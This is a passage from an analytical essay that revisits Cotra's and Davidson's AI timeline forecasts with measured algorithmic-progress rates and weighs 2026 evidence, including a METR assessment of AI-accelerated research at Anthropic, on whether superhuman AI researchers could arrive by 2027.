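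On a logarithmic scale, roughly three quarters of the error came from the forecasts of algorithmic progress. The forecasts of spending and chip prices were close. Companies also began to make each training run last longer, a smaller effect that both authors had left out.

A threefold improvement every year means that the computation needed for a given result halves about every seven and a half months. Cotra had assumed a halving time of two to three and a half years, because she expected progress towards TAI to be slower than in image recognition, where the measured halving time was 16 months. Alexander explains that later research suggested the opposite. The measured speed of progress can differ tenfold between tasks, and it is slow where researchers have already found most of the easy improvements. Matching an image classifier from 2012 was that kind of task, while the most advanced AI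 systems still had much room to improve.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. If GPT-3 took about 10^23 operations, Alexander's rounded figure, then the median for Cotra's medium-horizon anchor was about 11.5 factors of ten away in 2020. The time needed to cross that gap is

11.5 ÷ log₁₀(3.6) ≈ 21 years

at the expected rate, and

11.5 ÷ log₁₀(10.7) ≈ 11 years

at the measured one. The first gives 2041 and the second 2031.

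The version of Cotra's model worked through earlier, which also tracks budgets, put the medium-horizon date at about 2044. If algorithms improve threefold a year, her thousandfold limit on what they can save is dropped, and nothing else changes, the date is about 2032. With the limit in place, the date stays at 2044.

### Where the date of 2030 came from

Alexander is right that Davidson's model gives 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers, but measured growth rates account for only about half of the change in date. When Crox updated only the growth rates, the date for AI that could do all the work in the economy moved from about 2040 to late 2034.

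The other half came from a judgement about what AI could already do. Davidson's model links effective compute to the share of tasks that AI can automate, so a forecaster who knows today's share can estimate how much more compute full automation needs. Crox thought that the best systems of late 2024 could automate between 1% and 10% of the tasks in AI research, and used 2.5% as his central figure. This reduced the computation needed for full automation by a factor of 5,000, from 10^36 operations to 2 × 10^32. With both changes, the model gave a date of late 2028. The date people quote, 2030, is the average of several scenarios that ranged from 2026 to 2035.

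Crox acknowledged that the second change was more debatable than the first. It was hard to find data on how much research AI could automate, and a share of 0.25% or 15% would have moved the date substantially. So Davidson might not have published a date of 2030 even if he had known the true growth rates.

Cotra could have reduced the effect of her mistake by using a range of rates that included much faster progress, which would have given early dates more weight. Marius Hobbhahn, who guessed in 2022 that algorithms would improve faster than she had assumed, also thought the model was overconfident, because it used single values for the rate of algorithmic progress and the fall in chip prices. Cotra had put a very wide range on the computation TAI would need, but not on how quickly the world would approach it. Alexander notes that she gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the ones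 that now seem typical.

### Running Davidson's rule forward

Davidson's report on priors has no growth rate for algorithms to correct, but anyone can bring it up to date. Take his simplest version, with calendar years as trials and a first-trial probability of 1/300. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, there will have been 70 failures since 1956, with 10 trials left before the end of 2036. His formula gives

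10/(300 + 70 + 10 − 1) = 10/379

or 2.6%, down from 4.2%. Almost all of the drop is due to there being fewer years left. The six extra failures barely matter, and without them the answer would be 2.7%.

The version that counts researcher-years also falls, from 8% to about 5%, if AI research has kept growing at the 11% a year Davidson assumed. The version that counts computation would still give about 10%, his original figure, if computation kept growing at the measured rate, a factor of 3.6 a year, for another ten years. At that rate, computation doubles about 11 times in six years, which is as much growth as his low-spending case allowed for the whole period to 2036.

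The rule gives a lower probability of AGI after six years of rapid progress because it counts only the years that have passed without AGI. It treats a year in which AI learned to do much of a programmer's work the same as a year in which nothing happened. Davidson advises readers to adjust the result for what they know about AI, and that adjustment would now have to be large. To raise the probability of AGI by 2036 from 2.6% to 50%, the rest of the evidence would have to be about 37 times as likely if AGI arrives by then as if it doesn't.

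### AI in late 2026

Some of that evidence comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR's team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. Faster growth in training computation did not explain this, and the team tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

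Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also found strong evidence of acceleration, in three of the four measures of AI's abilities it examined. It fitted several curves to the measures and checked which ones best predicted data that had been held back.

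Epoch AI has also tested whether models can do its own staff's work, with less impressive results. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) judged the models by the standards they would apply to a colleague. The tasks included graphic design and planning research projects, and the leading models averaged 65% in October. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models the following month, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks, and none met the standard for an employee.

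The two findings are compatible, because a tool can make researchers much faster without being able to replace them, and most of METR's evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. But Davidson's definition of AGI covers virtually all cognitive tasks, so Epoch AI's tests are a good reason to think AI has not met it.

### What Cotra and Davidson think now

Cotra now works at METR, though she took no part in the assessment. She continued to underestimate AI progress after she joined. In January 2026, the best AI could complete software tasks that take a human expert about five hours, succeeding about half the time. Her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. By early March, a new model had reached about 12 hours, though that estimate was very rough. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that her forecasts already seemed much too conservative.

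Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (November 2026) called METR's report the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years. She argued that if overall progress has doubled, AI must be multiplying researchers' labour far more than twofold. Training computation is growing no faster than before, so all the extra progress must come from better algorithms, which must be arriving perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computation for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, the speed of discovery rises only with the square root of labour, so AI must be multiplying labour by four to nine (2² to 3²). Because faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, she guessed that the true figure was about ten.

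She wrote that if this acceleration feeds on itself, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. A naive extrapolation is not a considered forecast, but this date is much earlier than most outside researchers had projected, and much earlier than a median of 2050 or 2040.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, described a "strong update towards shorter timelines". AI was already speeding up research more than he had realised, and it was improving faster. He gave no new date. He was less sure what would happen after AI had taken over AI research completely, and thought it "could still go either way". Progress might keep accelerating until it produced superintelligence, or a shortage of computing power for experiments might hold it back.

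Forecast dates also depend on how the milestone is defined. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, pointed out that for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median. So neither author's recent comments on the automation of AI research directly replace the old forecasts of AGI and TAI.

### Whether 2027 is too early

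Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project reacted to METR's report within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted that AI would probably surpass human AI researchers during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed its development. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, a level of ability that would more than satisfy Davidson's definition of AGI.

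The forecast timelines may well prove too short. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) says he at first largely endorsed METR's findings but came to doubt that AI was behind most of the acceleration. METR had ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but not in that used for experiments. If computing power for experiments had grown at twice its usual rate, that alone could have made progress about 1.24 times as fast. Tadepalli thought such growth very likely, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to let them run more experiments.

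Tadepalli also distrusted informal Slack polls in which Anthropic employees reported that AI made them 12 times faster. Even a sevenfold speed-up would imply that Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the typical researcher would give up 40% of their team to keep the newest models rather than go back to an older one. He calculated that this implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times. That figure excludes the help the older model already gave, but this omission can't explain the whole gap between 1.3 and 12.

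He also objects that automating AI research might not quickly lead to AI that can do everything else, because other fields may need data that is slow to collect. This objection matters more for Davidson's and Cotra's definitions, and METR's assessment contains no evidence about it.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, took a position between the two. In *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026), he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worried that some people were overreacting. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

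These early dates could be wrong without the older forecasts being right. AGI could arrive eight years later than the AI Futures Project expects and still come 15 years before Cotra's original median. Her early probability would look better, since she gave TAI a 15% or 18% chance by 2036, but progress would have to slow greatly for her median to be right.

### What the errors say about how the authors worked

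Cotra assumed that effective compute would grow slowly, whereas someone who wanted to make AI look close would have assumed fast growth. Astral Codex Ten notes that her smaller errors also pushed the date back. Her assumption about spending, the clearest example of a choice that favoured early dates, turned out to be about right, which weakens the suspicion that she exaggerated it.

This does not rule out a bias towards short timelines, though. Cotra could have pushed every input towards early AI and still have forecast it too late, if progress was faster than anyone knew. The better evidence is that she had a measured halving time of 16 months and chose a longer one. Readers could see that choice in 2020, and later measurements only showed how much it mattered.

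The same reasoning applies to forecasts that turn out to be right. Kokotajlo got a median of about 2030 from Cotra's spreadsheet. If AGI arrives that year, his forecast will have been correct, but that won't show whether he chose his inputs to produce that date.

Predicting progress too late was also common, even among people with no reason to play AI down. Only three months before METR's report, Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the AI Futures Project's most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November 2026, according to Lifland and colleagues. When forecasters with such different expectations all underestimate progress, the error is weak evidence about any one forecaster's motives. That is a problem for both Yudkowsky's suspicion that Open Philanthropy chose late dates to seem respectable and the suspicion that it wanted early ones.

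The error about algorithms gives some support to the community version of the charge, that shared mistakes go uncorrected. Cotra acknowledged that she had done very little research on this input, and Hobbhahn later questioned her rate, yet Davidson's model still used a similarly low one in 2023. An outside specialist might have caught the problem sooner. But the mistake made AI look further away, which is the opposite of what critics who suspect a bias towards early AI would expect.
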